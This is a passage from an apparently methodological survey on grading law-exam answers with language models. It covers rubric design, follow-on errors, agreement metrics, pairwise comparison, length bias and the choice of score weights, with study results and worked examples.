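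For the windows, the rubric needs a second set of scored steps, not just neutral wording, because the choice between sales law and the law on contracts for work changes what a good answer says later. The grader first records which type of contract the student chose, and a program then applies the matching steps. The program shouldn't score both paths and keep the higher total. Otherwise, a student who calls the agreement a sale and then applies the law on contracts for work would benefit from the contradiction, which Nagl rules out.

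Writing out separate paths takes a lot of work. If a case contains three open questions, each with two possible answers that change what follows, and the answers can occur in any combination, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. An examiner can write out the one or two that many students will take, but not all of them.

Follow-on errors need a different instruction, because it is impractical to write a path for every possible mistake. Each criterion can specify whether the grader should apply the correct law or the student's own earlier decision. For example, one criterion could be "Draws the consequence for the refund that follows from the student's own answer on the right of return." The student who misread the date meets this criterion by writing that Anna gets nothing back. This criterion should carry few points because the step is easy. The grader still checks the calculation of the refund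 against the correct law.

This gets harder when the mistake leads into another area of law. Suppose that in a different case, a student applies sales law when only the law on contracts for work is defensible. To judge the rest of the answer fairly, the grader has to know how sales law would treat the defect, and the reference answer won't contain that. The grader may then mark correct sales law as wrong because it doesn't match the reference, or excuse a real mistake about sales law because it looks like a consequence of the first error.

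### Referring unforeseen solutions to a person

A rubric can't cover an approach that nobody foresaw, so Nagl wants the grader to send the examiner any answer that uses one, however confident the grader is in its score. The grader should also send contradictory answers and answers to which it couldn't apply some criteria.

A grader will not flag a new argument that it mistakes for an error. A program can help by flagging every script whose decision on an open question differs from the reference answer's, however the model grades the reasoning. It would still miss an unusual argument for the expected decision, so the examiner should also check scripts in which the model gave no credit for a long passage.

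The number of answers to review is manageable for one exam but not for every benchmark. On BenGER's short questions, flagging every decision the grader marked wrong would send about a quarter of the answers to a lawyer. The lawyer could instead start with the 222 answers, 3.5% of the total, in which the grader marked the decision wrong but the application sound. Nagl and colleagues regard these as cases in which a system contradicts its own reasoning, but a defensible alternative that the grader rejected could receive the same scores. A lawyer who read only those 222 would miss any defensible alternative whose reasoning the grader had also marked down.

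If the examiner accepts a new solution, equal treatment requires correcting the rubric and rechecking every script it affects, as Nagl points out, because an earlier student may have lost points for the same argument.

### Does the grader do what the prompt asks?

BenGER's prompt for full cases covers both alternatives and follow-on errors. This shows what Nagl and colleagues wanted the grader to do, but not whether the grader does it. Good overall agreement with human graders wouldn't show that either, because most answers in a test set may follow the expected path.

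In a literature search up to 12 October 2026, Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with alternative paths or follow-on errors. The survey proposes doing so with controlled versions of a real answer, where the examiner decides in advance how much each change may affect the score. For the sofa, an examiner could use these:

| Version of the answer | What should happen to the score |
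|---|---|
| Original: "yes", with a sound argument and the right refund | Starting point |
| An equally good "no" on the disputed point, scored under the examiner's rule for the short path | Stays about the same |
| The same "no" without its decisive reason | Falls |
| A misread date, with later steps that follow from it | Falls only by the amount the examiner set |
| The same misread date, plus an unrelated mistake about the refund in an auxiliary opinion | Falls further than with the misread date alone |

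The third and fifth versions catch a grader that gives credit too easily. A model that accepts every confident "no" would pass the second test, and one that ignores everything after the first mistake would pass the fourth. In the last comparison, both versions with the misread date need an auxiliary opinion so that they differ only in the new mistake.

The hardest part is writing a "no" answer that is as good as the "yes". Examiners often disagree by several points about a single script, so one lawyer's opinion that the two versions are equal is weak evidence. Several lawyers should grade both without knowing which was written first, and the test should cover more than one case. If the lawyers give the two versions similar grades but the model scores the "no" 20 points lower, the instruction to credit alternatives isn't working.

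## Does a rubric written for the task make the grades more accurate?

A task-specific rubric usually brings a model's grades closer to an expert's, but how much closer depends on the model and the exam. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by using 27 language models to grade 87 exam scripts by German law students, both with a rubric and without one.

### Four prompts for the same scripts

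Sixteen of the scripts are on a public law case in which a city bans feeding pigeons, although the ban was never on the council's agenda, and a resident who keeps feeding them sues over the order to stop. The other 71 are on a criminal law case about a driver who tampers with an inspection sticker, obstructs an overtaking car and persuades her sister to take the blame for speeding.

Each model graded every script three times under each of four prompts. The simplest prompt contained little beyond the case, the student's text and the grade scale. The other three added the instructor's marking instructions, along with a sample solution, a rubric or both. The table shows the weighted kappa between the models' grades and the human reference grades. The averages over all 27 models are calculated from the published results.

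| Prompt | GPT-5, public | GPT-5, criminal | GPT-5.1, public | GPT-5.1, criminal | All 27, public | All 27, criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | .58 | .31 | .60 | .18 | .15 | .06 |
| Solution | .79 | .39 | .47 | .15 | .36 | .16 |
| Rubric | .85 | .56 | .40 | .15 | .39 | .19 |
| Both | .91 | .60 | .36 | .09 | .49 | .22 |

Comparing the first row with any other overstates the effect of the rubric or solution, because the other rows also add the marking instructions. It is fairer to compare prompts that both include the instructions. The rubric added .12 in public law and .21 in criminal law when GPT-5 already had the solution, while the solution added only .07 and .04 when it already had the rubric.

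Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than detail. A sample solution contains more law than a rubric, but the model has to infer how many points each part is worth. The results for GPT-5 support this conclusion well, but those for the other models support it less. Using only the rubric worked better than using only the sample solution for 15 of the 27 models in public law and 16 in criminal law, and the averages differ by only about .03 in public law and .02 in criminal law.

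The rubrics also came with a table for converting points into grades, so a model's weighted kappa might improve just because the table gives the pass mark. Testing a prompt with the conversion table but no list of points would show how much of the benefit comes from the legal content.

More guidance doesn't always help. GPT-5.1 started about level with GPT-5 in public law, but each added document lowered its agreement. With the same documents, the agreement of its successor, GPT-5.2, rose from .36 to .87. The researchers ran all models on their providers' default settings, and we can't tell from the experiment why GPT-5.1 got worse. GPT-5 mini did best with the rubric alone, and adding the solution lowered its agreement from .70 to .64 in public law.

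### What .91 means on 16 scripts

In public law, GPT-5's best agreement with the instructor was .91, the same as the average for human assistants who had the same rubric. This comparison rests on only 16 scripts. If weighted kappa behaved like an ordinary correlation, a value of .91 from that many scripts would have a 95% interval from about .76 to .97. The study reports a much smaller spread of .016, but that covers only the differences between three runs on the same scripts.

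The 16 scripts are also unusually easy to tell apart. Strecker and colleagues, who collected them, had money for only 16 and picked ones that covered as much of the grade scale as possible. Agreement would probably be lower in an ordinary class, where more scripts are of similar quality.

Even at .91, many grades were off by enough for a student to notice. GPT-5 gave the instructor's exact grade 29% of the time and came within one point 67% of the time. It was at least two points too generous in 27% of cases and at least two points too strict in 6%. In criminal law, it came within one point only 42% of the time, and its larger errors were split almost evenly between too generous and too strict.

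The gap between .91 and .60 may not come from the difference between public and criminal law, because the two exams differ in almost everything else too.

| | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five-hour mock exam with only the statutes | Take-home paper written over several months, with any sources |
| Average length | 1,481 words | 6,573 words |
| Who set the reference grades | The instructor | Research assistants |
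| Who wrote the rubric | The instructor, who also graded with it | Another legal expert, after the grading |
| Agreement between human graders | .91 | Not measured |

The fourth row matters most for testing rubrics. The assistants who graded the criminal-law papers had a sample solution but not this rubric, and Al Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's weights may differ from what the instructor intended. A model could therefore follow the rubric perfectly and still disagree with the reference grades.

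The missing figure in the last row makes .60 hard to judge. If the assistants were about as reliable as a single BenGER reviewer, at .63, even a perfect grader could correlate with them at only about .79. An earlier study had Llama 3 and Mixtral grade the same criminal-law papers without a solution or a rubric. It found correlations near zero and concluded that the task was too complex for language models. GPT-5 reached .31 without either document and .60 with both, so better models and better prompts each account for part of the progress.

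Combining graders also helped. In public law, the median grade of three large open-weight models reached .88 with both documents, while the best of the three reached .79 alone. A university can run such models on its own computers, which matters because exam scripts are personal data.

### American finals

In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models on 205 students' answers to exams in four subjects from leading American law schools. Nagl reports that GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at .66 to .80 when it graded without guidance and .78 to .93 when it had the professor's rubric.

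If professors' grades were as noisy as in 1968, a model's correlation with one professor should not exceed about .76, yet the upper figure is .93. That limit assumes nobody can predict a professor's personal preferences. A rubric states those preferences, so a model can reproduce them. The .93 correlation is good evidence that GPT-5 graded like this professor, but not that a colleague at another school would have given the same grades. The same is true of the German mock exam, where one instructor wrote the case, the solution and the rubric and also set the reference grades.

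Constant errors also don't affect correlation, so these figures don't show whether the model would have given the right number of As. This matters less in American schools, which often grade on a curve, than in a German exam with a fixed pass mark.

One professor regraded one question, and the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers examined the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Cope and colleagues therefore suggest using models to check a professor's grading and to give students feedback on practice exams.

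### The same rubric in human hands

Strecker and colleagues tested people and models on the same scripts. Fourteen assistants graded the 16 public-law scripts for €8 each. All fourteen had the solution, and eight also had the rubric.

The spread between graders fell from 5.25 points without the rubric to 2.94 with it, which may understate the rubric's effect. The group with the rubric had more graders, and if the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest grade, having more graders tends to widen it slightly. If grades also follow a bell curve, the two gaps correspond to standard deviations of about 2.1 and 1.0 points, which would mean the rubric cut disagreement by about half.

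A bad rubric would make all the graders wrong in the same way, so closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. A shared rubric doesn't always produce agreement, either. Nagl cites a British project in which shared criteria, used without moderation of the marks, did not make law marking consistent.

A start-up from Cologne and a research project at the University of Passau each had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade with and without the rubric. According to Nagl, the models' grades were mostly closer to the instructor's with it. This does not independently support *GradeLegal*, which reused the 16 scripts and the rubric. Comparing the two studies does give some indication of how much the rest of the procedure matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the solution and the rubric both times, but reached a kappa of .76 in the earlier study and .88 in the later one. With so few scripts, some of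 that difference may be chance.

### How finely should criteria be cut?

A rubric can award up to 15 points for "application to the facts", or it can list single requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the second design for a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions. The benchmark has 12,337 yes/no criteria, with an average of 22 for each request for legal advice and 10 for each exam question. Under its writing rules, a criterion may test only one requirement, so citing a provision, stating its conditions and applying it to the facts should be three criteria.

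The rule is hard to follow. In a published example, a mechanic with an unpaid bill, a lender with a registered mortgage, and someone who took the car as a pledge all have claims on the same car. The answer ranks the three creditors correctly but cites no article. One criterion requires it to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and to state that the mechanic comes first. The answer does only the second, so it gets no credit on that criterion. Other criteria credit it for putting the mechanic first, for putting the mortgage before the pledge, and for giving the complete order. The last mostly repeats the other two, although another rule forbids testing the same point twice.

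Some of the better agreement on yes/no criteria can come from the coarser scale rather than from more accurate grading. Suppose an expert scores three answers 4, 8 and 14 out of 15 for application, and a model scores them 5, 10 and 12. The two never agree exactly. If any score of at least 7 becomes a "yes", both graders give no, yes, yes. They now agree perfectly, but the model is no more accurate, and the grades no longer distinguish the 8 from the 14. The conversion can also enlarge a disagreement. If the expert gives a fourth answer 7 and the model gives it 6, the one-point difference becomes 15 points under a single yes/no criterion worth 15.

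Several small criteria avoid much of this loss. For Anna's sofa, an examiner could give 5 points for using the eight days, 5 for noting that grey was a standard colour and 5 for explaining why that matters. The total can still be 0, 5, 10 or 15. Graders may also agree better because they have something definite to look for in each criterion and don't have to decide what a 9 looks like. To find out whether better agreement comes from clearer criteria or only from lost detail, a researcher could collect scores on a scale, convert them to yes/no afterwards, and compare agreement on those with agreement on criteria that were yes/no from the start. If the two are equal, the new format has only discarded information.

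The yes/no format doesn't guarantee agreement. Nagl lists a kappa of .59 between the model grader and the experts on individual LexRubric criteria, and of .64 between attorneys on yes/no criteria for American legal research. The experts in ProfBench reached .91, so the content of a criterion seems to matter at least as much as the number of possible answers.

Chen and colleagues mainly validate their grader's rankings of AI systems. On 50 questions, their grader ordered pairs of systems the same way as an expert 90% of the time, averaged over three experts. Across a larger set of systems, other model graders agreed with theirs on about 99% of pairs. Ranking six quite different systems is much easier than giving one answer the right number of points.

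### One call or many?

Writing fine-grained criteria and grading them one at a time are separate decisions. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of grading the same answers. For 235 school essays, a model graded either with the original rubric in one call or with a version that another model had split into weighted sub-criteria. For 48 biology answers, experts had already listed 1 to 22 items that each answer should contain, and the model graded all the items in one call or one at a time. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale.

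| Grader | Essays, original rubric | Essays, split rubric | Biology, one call | Biology, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

Splitting the essay rubric made every grader worse, though GPT-4.1 only slightly. Grading item by item helped the three smaller models with biology, Claude 3.5 Haiku most of all, and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to consider many criteria at once. On another task, involving records of AI agents ordering DNA, grading item by item produced larger errors with all five models.

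None of these models is recent, none reasons at length before answering, and none of the tasks involved law. Most of the differences on the biology task are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the pattern matches the American finals, where the most detailed rubric gave the best results but scoring each element separately added nothing. An examiner can therefore write detailed criteria without assuming that each one needs its own call. Separate calls may still be worth making to reduce the halo effect, or to show a student exactly where they gained and lost points.

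The study's headline result, a drop in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points with a single rubric, comes from a comparison with weaker models that had the same rubric. It therefore measures the difference between models, not the benefit of having a rubric.

### What an expert rubric costs

For LexRubric, three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each received between $44 and $74 for the reference answer and criteria. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. Some of that money paid for questions left out of the final benchmark because their rubrics still failed to separate strong answers from weak ones after revision.

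Whether $177 is expensive for a rubric depends on how many answers it is used to grade. In a class of 200 students, it costs less than a dollar per script, which adds little to the €8 that a German assistant earned for marking one. In a benchmark that tests 18 AI systems once on each question, it costs almost $10 per answer. Benchmark developers therefore have a much stronger reason than examiners to let a model write the criteria.

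### How much worse are model-written rubrics?

Nagl concludes from several comparisons that model-written rubrics fall short of expert ones, but in those comparisons the model wrote without a reference solution. An examiner usually has one, so the gap might be smaller in practice. The nearest legal evidence comes from Korean bar-exam questions, for which a model wrote rubrics from expert solutions and attorneys reviewed 27% of them. Grades based on these rubrics correlated with attorneys' scores at about .8, and at .7 on hard questions. There were no expert rubrics for the same questions, so the size of the gap in law is unknown.

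In RAND's study, a model rewrote an existing expert rubric in more detail. On the school essays, the new version made little difference for four of the five graders. But on a task about whether AI systems had complied with harmful requests, the errors became three to five times as large. Extra detail can increase errors, perhaps by turning an expert's incidental choices into requirements, as Rubricon's over-specific criteria did.

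The evidence from essay scoring is more encouraging. Nagl cites a study in which rubrics that a model had refined against human-scored essays did as well as detailed human-written ones. That method requires graded answers, which an examiner doesn't have before a new exam. It also changes the standard, because criteria and weights that best reproduce past grades will also reproduce the graders' habits.

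### What the expert still has to decide

A reference solution doesn't determine how many points each step is worth or which alternatives are equally good. A model asked for a complete rubric will fill these gaps with guesses that look just like the parts it took from the solution. Nagl therefore wants every line of a draft rubric to show its source. Part of such a draft for Anna's case might look like this.

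| Line in the draft | Origin | What the expert decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Cites section 12" | Solution | Whether describing the rule without its number is enough |
| "Explains that grey was a standard colour" | Solution | Whether the question is open, in which case the line favours students who say "yes" |
| "5 of 20 points for the time limit" | Model's proposal | Whether counting eight days deserves a quarter of the points |
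| "Notes that Anna must return the sofa at her own cost" | Model's assumption | Whether the Act says so, and whether the task asks about it |

The expert also still sets the pass mark. Nagl explains that under German law an examiner must take some account of average results when setting it, and a solution sketch contains no information about how students usually do.

Reading through a draft rubric may not reveal its faults. In RAND's study, a person checked the wording and weights of the split rubrics before use and found nothing to change. Graders using them still did worse on the essays than graders using the original rubric, and their errors on the task about harmful requests rose by at least 70%. An expert who adopts a model's draft should therefore grade some real answers with it first.

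## How is a scheme tested before its scores are relied on?

Once a model has graded some real answers, an examiner can compare its marks with those of experts. Deciding how close the marks must be is hard because experts also disagree with one another. The three reviewers who graded each of BenGER's 45 sample solutions were 23.9 points apart on average, on a scale of 100. A model whose marks differ from their average by ten points could be better or worse than a typical reviewer.

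### When may a model replace one grader?

In 2025 Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, which compares the model with each member of a panel in turn.

1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For every answer that this reviewer graded, check who came closer to the average of the remaining reviewers, the model or the reviewer.
3. Take the share of answers on which the reviewer was at least as close, and subtract the share on which the model was.
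4. Count a win for the model if a significance test shows that this difference is below an allowance, written ε.
5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three reviewers give a solution 50, 60 and 70 points and the model gives it 62. If we leave out the reviewer who gave 50, the other two average 65, which is 3 points from the model's score and 15 from that reviewer's. The model is also closer than the reviewer who gave 70 to the average of the other two, but not closer than the reviewer who gave 60, because the other two average exactly 60.

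The allowance gives the model some credit for being cheaper than an expert. Nagl and colleagues set it at 0.15. If there are no ties, a model has to be closer than the expert more than 42.5% of the time, so it can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. With few answers, however, it has to be closer much more often than that to reach statistical significance.

### Thirty human answers and fifteen from models

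People wrote 30 of the 45 BenGER solutions, and half of those came from people who could use a chatbot. AI systems wrote the other 15. Each solution had three reviewers from a pool of five, and the main grader was GPT-5.4 mini.

| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 30 | 15 |
| Correlation with the mean of three reviewers | .76 | .64 |
| Average distance from that mean, out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
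| Kappa for pass or fail | .60 | .40 |
| Model at least as close as the reviewer set aside | 55 of 90 | 18 of 45 |
| Wins against reviewers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

The grading model's correlation of .76 with the average of three reviewers is about as good as a person's. A single reviewer's reliability in this study was .63, so another reviewer would correlate with that average at roughly .73. The reviewers were more reliable on the model-written solutions, at .69, so a person would reach about .77 there, well above the grading model's .64.

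Both verdicts rest on very few answers. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 solutions of a given kind, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. On the model-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini was closer than one reviewer on 6 of 9, and Claude Opus 4.7 was closer than a reviewer on 7 of 9, but neither result counted as a win. A model can therefore fail just because there was too little data. But one reviewer beat GPT-5.4 mini on 10 of 11 model-written solutions, which is hard to explain by the small sample.

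The pass is no more certain. With five reviewers, the share of wins can only move in steps of 0.2. When Nagl and colleagues resampled the solutions, the 95% interval around GPT-5.4 mini's share of 0.6 ran from 0.15 or 0.20 (the paper gives both) to 0.95. Leaving out two solutions that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to score raised its rival's share to 0.8. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction, which seems right.

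They also tested five other models as graders. Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed on the human-written solutions, and none of the six passed on the model-written ones. This matters because the benchmark's leaderboard consists entirely of model-written answers.

### Three Swiss experts

*LEXAM* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams at the University of Zurich, has a clearer result. Three legal experts independently scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The automatic grader took the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, so that one overly generous model could not raise the result. With ε set at 0, the grader had to be closer than each expert more than half the time. It was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers and won against all three experts.

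This is good evidence that the combination can stand in for one of these experts on these exams. It may be a little too favourable, because the researchers tried several models and combinations, apparently on the same 50 answers. The best of many candidates usually performs somewhat better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones.

The experts also disagreed enough to leave a model plenty of room to outperform them. Their scores correlated at .70 on average, but typically differed by about two points out of ten for the same answer. A grader that avoids extreme scores does well against such a panel. Where experts split, as the three Thai examiners did, a model can even outperform all of them by giving a middle mark that none of them would have given.

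Nagl distinguishes machine learning, where a grader is good if it predicts the scores people would give, from examination law, where the grader has to apply a stated standard and justify the result. Agreement with experts is evidence that a model applies the standard, but a model can also agree with them for other reasons.

### The same ranking with different pass rates

All six of BenGER's graders scored the same answers by the twelve AI systems. The table compares the graders' rankings, pass rates at 50 points and strictness. A strictness offset is the average difference between a grader's scores and the reviewers' average for the same solutions, so a positive number means the grader is too generous.

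| Grader | Rank correlation with main grader | Offset, human-written | Offset, model-written | Pass rate | Pass rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (main) | – | 0.0 | −0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .97 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .94 | +2.1 | +5.8 | 59% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .95 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .92 | +6.8 | +18.2 | 74% | 46% |
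| Qwen3.5 397B | .92 | +8.7 | +16.7 | 88% | 58% |

The graders rank the systems in nearly the same order, but their pass rates range from 58% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, ranks ninth of twelve with the main grader and eighth with Qwen. Its average score is 49.3 with the main grader, which is a fail on BenGER's key, and 65.1 with Qwen, which is a grade of 8.

Subtracting each grader's offset narrows the range of pass rates to between 46% and 62%, but Gemini goes from the second most generous grader to the strictest. A single number can't fully correct a grader whose generosity varies from one answer to the next, and Gemini is far more generous to AI systems than to people. An examiner who measured Gemini's offset on AI-written samples and then applied it to students would subtract about eleven points too many.

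A grader can also have an offset near zero and still make large errors on individual solutions. GPT-5.4 mini's offset on the human-written solutions is −0.01 because its overly high and overly low scores cancel out, but its typical error on a single solution is 10.8 points, or 2.7 German grades.

### Grading the same answer again

A language model can give a different score when it grades the same answer again, because it chooses its words partly at random. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini grade the AI systems' solutions three more times and found that its scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 points. The 23.9-point gap between three reviewers corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the model's repeated scores vary far less than the scores of different reviewers.

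Near the pass mark, 3.45 points is still a lot. If a solution would score 52 on average over many runs, and the scores follow a bell curve, a single run fails it about 28% of the time. The average of three runs fails it about 16% of the time. An examiner can therefore easily reduce this error by averaging several runs, and can send a colleague any scripts that pass in some runs and fail in others. More runs don't help with an offset or a misunderstood criterion, because the model repeats those mistakes every time.

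### Comparing answers in pairs

Some researchers doubt that experts should score answers with a rubric at all, because it may be easier to read two answers and say which is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as drafting arguments against a motion or summarising a credit agreement.

In such a test, it is hard to know which answer is better, so Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert's rubric or compared the three in pairs.

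| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, per task | .91 | .15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A coin toss would put the higher level ahead 50% of the time, so the rubric scores barely beat chance. The rank correlations look much further apart than the percentages because each comparison pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of the 17 will be right more than 90% of the time.

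When Yang and colleagues compared answers from two quality levels criterion by criterion, the rubric scores were equal in about three quarters of cases. A criterion such as "identifies the notice period" can't separate an excellent answer from an intermediate one if both identify it.

Length is a serious problem for the comparison because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer text would easily have beaten the lawyers. In a follow-up, Claude rewrote the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one, and twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

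Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage that comes from everything except length, and L the advantage of being longer. Reversing the lengths turns L into a disadvantage of the same size:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Without a difference in length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not much better than the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody has repeated the reversal with the rubric. The extra text may also have improved the weaker answers. But length clearly accounts for much of the lawyers' large lead in the original experiment.

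Nagl also objects that the three levels differed on every dimension at once, from precision to depth, whereas real answers are often thorough but imprecise, or clear but shallow. Nagl adds that an overall impression works best when an answer is similarly good or bad on every dimension. Yang and colleagues tested this with mixed answers, using GPT-5.4 as the grader. It ranked the better answer higher 58% of the time when comparing answers and 45% when scoring them, a gap similar to the one for uniform answers. That weakens the objection for model graders, but no lawyers judged the mixed answers.

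The other objection, that a preference supplies neither reasons nor a grade, is harder to answer. A student who learns that 14 of 20 other scripts were better still doesn't know what their own script lacked or whether it passed. An examiner could compare every script with one that just passes, which would show which scripts pass but wouldn't give the reasons.

All eight models that Yang and colleagues tried as graders also did better by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric. GPT-5.4's rubric scores put the excellent answer ahead of the intermediate one on only 37% of tasks, but on 83% when deductions were left out. On average, it gave intermediate answers 9.4 points and deducted 1.9, for a net score of 7.5, while it gave excellent answers 10.3 and deducted 3.0, for a net score of 7.3. The excellent answers were about twice as long, which left more to object to. Anyone who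 adds negative points to a rubric should therefore check whether they fall mainly on the most detailed answers.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, also found that models without a rubric judged long research reports better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them. The reports were nearly equal in length, so length can't explain the result. But the order they treated as correct came from rubric scores, checked by people, so the finding isn't an argument against rubrics. Paired comparisons are probably most useful for testing a rubric. If several lawyers clearly prefer one of two equally long answers but both get the same rubric score, the rubric is missing a criterion.

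### Test answers with known scores

Controlled versions of an answer can test for more than alternatives and follow-on errors, and with a point scheme the examiner can give each version an exact expected score. For example, the 20-point scheme for Anna's sofa gives 2 points for citing section 12, 3 for the time limit, 4 for the meaning of "specifications", 9 for arguing whether choosing grey counts as one, and 2 for a result that follows from the argument. This example assumes that the question about grey is open and that students must discuss every point.

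| Test answer | Expected score | Likely fault if the score is different |
|---|---|---|
| Empty page | 0 | Criteria that reward the absence of an error |
| "Yes, Anna may return the sofa." | 0 | Points for a bare result |
| "Section 12, 14 days, specifications, standard range. Yes." | 2 | Buzzword credit |
| A 10-point answer with three irrelevant paragraphs added | 10, or less if the scheme penalises irrelevance | A preference for length |
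| A 20-point answer in different words | 20 | Matching the wording of the reference answer |
| An equally good argument that Anna must keep the sofa | 20 | Treating the reference result as the only one |
| A 20-point answer that misreads 9 March as 19 March and therefore says "no" | 17 | Penalising the follow-on error as well |
| A 20-point answer without its main reason, that the seller can sell the grey sofa to someone else | 11 to 13 | Filling in reasoning that isn't there |

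The padded answer has to be made from a mediocre one, because padding can't raise a perfect answer's score even if the grader prefers longer answers. For the same reason, the examiner should write the paraphrase and the alternative at several levels of quality.

Chance differences between runs limit what these tests can detect. With a standard deviation of 3.45 points out of 100 and three runs of each version, two versions have to differ by about 5.5 points (about one point on the 20-point scheme) before the difference is clearly more than chance. With ten runs of each, a difference of 3 points out of 100 is enough. Most of the mistakes in the table are larger than 5.5 points, so three runs are usually enough.

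A developer who finds a fault will change the prompt and try again. After a few rounds, the prompt may fit these eight answers without being any better on others, so it is worth keeping a second set of answers, on a different case, for a final check. A comparison with experts is still needed, because a grader that handles every planted fault can misjudge ordinary scripts.

### Which grades depend on the weights?

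The weights in a scheme are partly a matter of choice. Few examiners could explain why a result should be worth 40 points rather than 35. If the model returns a score for each part, a program can recalculate every total using other reasonable weights, and the model doesn't have to grade anything again.

Here are three invented answers to a short question, with the weights for result, norms, application and clarity at the top. The pass mark is 50, and a wrong result does not cap the score.

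| Answer | Share earned for result / norms / application / clarity | 40/25/25/10 | 30/30/30/10 | 20/35/35/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, good reasons | 100% / 80% / 80% / 90% | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| Right result, thin reasons | 100% / 40% / 30% / 80% | 65.5 | 59 | 52.5 |
| Wrong result, good reasons | 0% / 80% / 80% / 90% | 49 | 57 | 65 |

The first row hardly changes. The last answer fails with BenGER's weights for short questions and passes with the other two sets. It passes whenever the result carries less than about 39 points, so it fails only because of a point or two of weight, and nobody could justify a weight that precisely.

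A short formula shows which answers are at risk. If an examiner moves d points from application to the result, a total changes by

d × (share earned for the result − share earned for application).

Changing the weights given to the result and the reasoning affects an answer's score only if one is better than the other. The examiner needs to recheck only the answers whose new score crosses a grade boundary.

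Nagl and colleagues did a similar check by dropping the points for form, and the ranking of the AI systems did not change. For an exam, it is useful to list the scripts whose grades change. If there are only a few, a colleague can read them. If there are many, the examiner needs a better reason for the weights than habit, and should decide on that reason before grading starts.

### Fitting the weights to human grades

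A statistician can take a few hundred scripts that people have already graded and calculate which weights on the part scores best predict those grades. This usually raises the agreement between the model and the graders, but the new weights reflect how those people graded, which may differ from the standard they were supposed to apply.

Suppose the published scheme gives clarity 10 points, but tired graders rewarded smooth writing, so the weight that best fits their scores is 25. A model with the fitted weights then penalizes clumsy writing by design, although writers were told clarity was minor, and it reproduces the graders' bias more reliably than the graders did. If the graders had different priorities, the fitted weights blend those priorities and may not match anyone's view of the exam.

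The calculation can go wrong even when the graders were careful. If all the past students got the result right, the data can't show how many points a wrong result should lose. The calculation may then give the result a weight of zero, so a student who gets it wrong next year would lose no points. When scores on two parts nearly always rise and fall together, as those for norms and application often do, the data can't show how to divide the points between them, and a few different scripts could reverse the split.

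The statistician's choice of grades also matters. For example, research assistants graded the criminal-law papers in *GradeLegal* before anyone wrote the rubric, so weights fitted to those grades would replace the rubric author's priorities with the assistants'. Nagl explains that under German law, examiners set their own standard for a task and must apply it to every script alike. A weight taken from other people's grades is not the examiner's standard unless the examiner adopts it, and telling a student that it best reproduces past marks doesn't explain why an argument lost six points. Correcting a strictness offset has a similar but milder effect, because it adopts the strictness of the panel that supplied the comparison grades.

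Fitted weights are still useful for finding where graders depart from the scheme, such as when clarity is worth 10 points in the scheme but 25 in practice. The remedy may be to train the graders or to publish a scheme that gives clarity more points, but students should know the new weights before they sit the exam.
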